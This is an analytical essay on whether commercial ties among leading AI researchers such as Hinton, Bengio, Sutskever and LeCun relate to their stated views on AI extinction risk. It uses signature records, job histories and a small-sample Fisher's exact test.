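Sutskever's clearest statement is from 2023, when he wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that nobody had a way to control it. He wrote this in an OpenAI announcement, so it was company policy as well as his own opinion. Goodfellow, who invented a well-known method for generating images, signed the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. His signature is weaker evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is than an estimate would be, because someone who put the risk at 0.1% could still want reducing it to be a global priority. Alexander reported in 2026 that LeCun says he isn't worried.

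Girshick, He, Zisserman, Dean and Vinyals are not known for a clear position on extinction risk, so their views count as missing rather than unconcerned. When He commented on Bengio's millionth citation, for instance, he talked about the popularity of machine learning and gave no indication of his view on risk.

Andrew Ng is not among the ten, but he is one of the most prominent sceptics. At the August conference he objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". He also accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws passed against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

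| Researcher | View on catastrophic risk | Date and source | Company job now | Company job ever | Founder or investor now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Concerned | June 2026, Cooper | No | Yes | None known |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Concerned | August 2026, Buntz | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Concerned | 2023, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ian Goodfellow | Concerned | May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Yes (2023) | Yes | None known |
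| Yann LeCun | Not concerned | 2026, Alexander | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He, Girshick, Zisserman, Dean and Vinyals | Missing | – | – | Yes | – |
| Andrew Ng (outside the ten) | Not concerned | August 2026, Buntz | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dashes mark ties that can't affect the comparison, because there is no view to set beside them.

Yoshua Bengio's website lists a professorship in Montreal, the scientific leadership of LawZero and an advisory role at Mila, none of which is a company job. But he co-founded Element AI, a start-up later sold to the software company ServiceNow. Hinton has no company job now, but the AI developer Cohere named him among its investors in 2021, so he has a financial interest unless he has sold his stake. Sutskever leads Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in June 2024. It reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to KDnuggets' *Top 10 AI Influencers of 2026*.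 LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start an AI company. Goodfellow worked for Google DeepMind when he signed. He has no publicly known shareholding, but Google pays many of its senior staff partly in shares.

Ng used to lead Google Brain and now runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. Cheap open-weight models are useful to these companies, so he has a financial interest in the law he was arguing about. His financial interests conflict, however, because he also joined the board of Amazon in 2024, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, one of the companies that critics most often accuse of spreading fear.

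The "concerned" column also combines people whose reasons for concern may be very different. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* warns that two people can give the same high probability of catastrophe, even though one thinks nobody can prevent it and the other thinks people could prevent it but won't. If governments acted, the second person's estimate might fall sharply, but the first person's wouldn't.

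The position of Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, is hard to code. She spoke at the same conference as Hinton and Ng, acknowledged the security risks and asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. Her complaint was about how people talk about AI, and she gave no view on how likely a catastrophe is, so her position should also be coded as missing rather than unconcerned.

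### Who signed the 2023 statement

Four of the ten (Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Goodfellow) are among the several hundred names displayed below the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The other six (LeCun, He, Girshick, Zisserman, Dean and Vinyals) are not, and neither are Ng and Li.

Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement in large numbers. When it came out, the Center pointed out in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that both LeCun and Meta were missing. This pattern is consistent with researchers following their company's line, at least in public, but it fits just as well with worried people having chosen to work at companies that share their worry. Some Meta employees did sign, since the list includes a research scientist at Meta AI and a marketing director at Meta.

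A missing signature is poor evidence that someone is unconcerned. Six of Anthropic's seven founders signed. The seventh, Jack Clark, didn't, but he later wrote the warning about AI that provoked Sacks. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, hadn't signed when The Decoder published its report, although he had just told the US Senate that AI companies needed more regulation. People don't sign statements because they disagree, dislike the wording or the other signatories, or were never asked.

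### Does the pattern survive a change of coding?

Suppose that, among ten researchers, two of the five with commercial ties are concerned about existential risk, compared with four of the five without. With so few people, even a gap as large as 40% to 80% could easily be a coincidence.

Fisher's exact test calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce an association between ties and views at least as strong as the one observed. The ten researchers' views can be pictured as a shuffled deck of cards, six reading "concerned" and four reading "not concerned", from which five are dealt to the researchers with ties. If ties have nothing to do with views, each of the 252 possible hands is equally likely.

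| "Concerned" cards dealt to the five with ties | Number of hands |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 6 |

The real hand contained two "concerned" cards. Hands with one, two, four or five are at least as uneven, and there are 6 + 60 + 60 + 6 = 132 of them. The p-value is therefore 132/252, or about 0.52, which means shuffled cards would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

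In a sample of ten researchers, an association between commercial ties and views on risk can be statistically significant only if almost everyone fits the pattern. If all five researchers without ties were concerned and none of the five with ties were, the p-value would be 0.008, because only 2 of the 252 ways to choose which five have ties would produce such an uneven split. One exception, such as a concerned researcher with a tie, raises it to 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. A second exception, an unconcerned researcher without a tie, raises it to 0.21. Whether the result is significant can therefore depend on how a study classifies one person, such as Hinton.

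Among the real researchers, only six have a known view, and that includes Ng.

| Tie counted | Concerned, with tie | Concerned, without tie | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company job now | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.47 |
| Company job now or in the past | 4 of 6 | Nobody in this group | No comparison possible |
| Founder or investor now | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.47 |

In the first row, both researchers without a company job are worried, while half of those with one are not, which fits the claim that money breeds complacency. The second row allows no comparison, because everyone has worked for a company at some point. The third row has the same numbers as the first, but Hinton joins the group with ties because of Cohere, and Goodfellow leaves it because he has no known investment. If Goodfellow's likely Google shares counted, Bengio would be the only person without a tie.

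Leaving out Ng, who isn't one of the ten, changes the first and third rows to 2 of 3 researchers with a tie and 2 of 2 without one. The p-value is then 1, meaning that every way of assigning the positions among these researchers would give a split at least as uneven.

No coding of these six researchers' ties could have produced a significant result. Even the most uneven arrangement, with ties for only LeCun and Ng, would occur by chance in one of 15 random assignments, a p-value of 0.067. The test also treats the six opinions as independent. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known each other for decades and wrote a famous review article together, and Sutskever was Hinton's student, so the six provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

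### Before and after a change of job

Following one researcher through a job change avoids some of these problems, because their personality, training and research field mostly stay the same. It then matters whether their view changed before or after their commercial ties did.

In the most famous case, Matuschak notes in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* that Hinton quit Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak openly about the risks. By his own account, then, he was already worried while Google was paying him, and he felt freer to talk after leaving. This is some evidence that a company job makes people more careful in public, and it counts against the idea that his salary had stopped him from seeing the danger. But one man's history can't rule out that the salary delayed his change of mind.

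In April 2023 Bengio said that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion, and that a year earlier he probably wouldn't have signed a letter calling for a pause. He worked at a university before and after the change, and had no company job to leave. Hinton has also said that his view changed only shortly before he left Google. The two had different ties but changed their minds at about the same time, and both cited the technology's progress. The simplest explanation is that both were reacting to the same new systems, though they may also have influenced each other.

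LeCun did not become more worried about AI risk after leaving Meta, as he might have if the company had been keeping him quiet or shaping his opinion. He said he left to pursue a different kind of AI research. His case is evidence against an explanation based on Meta in particular. But it doesn't show what he would think with no commercial tie, because he went straight to founding another AI company, and a founder may have more at stake than an employee.

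Sutskever also moved between companies. He was worried about AI risk while at OpenAI in 2023, and the following year he founded a company whose only stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence. The company benefits from this concern, because a safe superintelligence sounds more valuable the more dangerous people think superintelligence is. But it can't have caused his concern, which came first. His tie to OpenAI is harder to rule out as a cause, because he had worked there since its founding.

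Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has moved in and out of industry more than any of the others. In 2023, when he had left OpenAI and was running a non-profit research centre, he put the chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future by then at 46%. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios reports that he also wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". He made this statement publicly just as he took up a post at the company, but it is conditional and gives no probability, so it doesn't show whether his estimate has risen or fallen.

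Geoffrey Irving's case is closer to Hinton's. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 while leading an alignment team at Google DeepMind. He now works for a non-profit. In September 2026 he told Reuters that AI companies should "just slow down" and were exaggerating how much they needed to coordinate first, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He seems to have been worried about AI all along. His criticism of companies may have become sharper because he was free to speak, or because the companies had since behaved worse.

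None of these researchers is known to have started or stopped worrying about existential risk because of a job change. This is evidence against commercial ties strongly affecting beliefs, but only mild evidence, because all of them were famous and could easily find other work. That makes them harder to influence than a junior researcher who needs the salary. Their own explanations for their views are also of limited use, because someone whose salary had unconsciously shaped their opinion would sincerely give some other reason.

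### Company staff in September 2026

In September 2026, several people who worked at AI companies or had very recently left them said publicly that AI might kill everyone. The first was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. In a post that drew more than 110 million views, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

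Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". The interviewees said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

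These statements show that a commercial tie doesn't always keep researchers from voicing concern. Hubinger's is an especially strong counterexample because he criticized his own employer's preparations. Researchers at AI companies had also voiced concern earlier. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said her chance of dying from AI before 2100 was about 20%, and Kokotajlo, who still worked at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70%.

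This doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that commercial ties keep most concern from being voiced. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, suppose 400 are seriously worried and 390 of those keep quiet to protect their careers. The other ten would still be enough to generate a week of news coverage. Nobody can tell from ten public statements whether they come from most of the worried employees or a small fraction of them.

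The people who spoke are also a selected group. Hubinger, Nanda and Ceron Uribe all work on safety, a field that attracts people who are already worried, and Palisade was collecting testimony from people with concerns. Hubinger and Nanda had both signed the extinction statement in 2023. The September statements are therefore weak evidence of what researchers who build products think, and they can't be used to estimate how many of those researchers would give a figure near 10%.

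Some observers saw Hubinger's post as deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The timing gives some grounds for suspicion, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its main future product would be an odd way to raise its share price. Existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg made a similar point in 2023, when he asked what other business advertised like this and imagined an oil company boasting that it was wrecking the climate while inviting people to buy its shares. The comparison is imperfect, because a warning about AI can also advertise its power, while climate damage doesn't make oil more useful. Axios also reports that many people saw the post as a communications disaster, which makes a deliberate marketing plan less likely.

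Anthropic's warnings to investors are weaker evidence of sincerity. Before the company filed to go public, Reuters reported that it would tell investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks and can be sued if they leave one out, so lawyers might want that warning in the filing whatever the staff believed.

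### Testing the slogan

PauseAI's claim about the most-cited researchers' views is basically right. Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever, who are among the most-cited people in AI, all signed the extinction statement, and each has separately said that AI could be catastrophic. Concern about extinction is therefore not limited to cranks or outsiders.

The slogan about Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever is much weaker as evidence that great scientists are especially worried. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If three respondents were picked at random, all three would be in that group about one time in five (0.58³ ≈ 0.20). Only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and all three would be in that smaller group about one time in eighteen. Hinton and Bengio have both given figures of 10% or more, but Sutskever hasn't given one.

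A list of only three also leaves out LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. *Experts are highly concerned*, a campaigning page that uses the same slogan, is more complete because it adds that LeCun and Ng have dismissed existential risk. In a list of ten, four are concerned, LeCun is not, and the views of the other five are missing. The share who are concerned could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of those five are, to 90%, if all of them are.

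Ranking researchers by h-index instead of citations would change the list. Sutskever would rank much lower because his citations come from relatively few papers. Michael Jordan, David Haussler and Takeo Kanade all had a higher h-index than Hinton in May 2020, and of these three, only Haussler appears among the displayed signatories of the extinction statement.

The claim that all three put safety before money is best supported for Hinton, who gave up a job at Google. Bengio now leads a non-profit, but he already had a university post and had less to give up. Sutskever was still at OpenAI when PauseAI posted its message. He has since founded a company that raised $3 billion from investors, so he no longer has to choose between safety and money, though he may well care more about safety.

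People also use citations to argue the opposite. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald answers that they don't. He starts with the answers ten AI experts gave on the website Metafact. Eight thought it unlikely or extremely unlikely that AI threatened humanity's existence, and two thought it likely or nearly certain. He then lists their citation counts to show that the sceptics are more distinguished.

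But MacDonald's list of sceptics has nine names for eight answers, because he added LeCun, who had 293,633 citations. The other eight had about 45,600 between them, so LeCun accounts for 87% of the sceptics' citations. The only person MacDonald added to the worried side was Yudkowsky, who had 1,021 citations and no academic post. Hinton and Bengio each had more citations than LeCun, and adding either of them to the worried side would have reversed the result.
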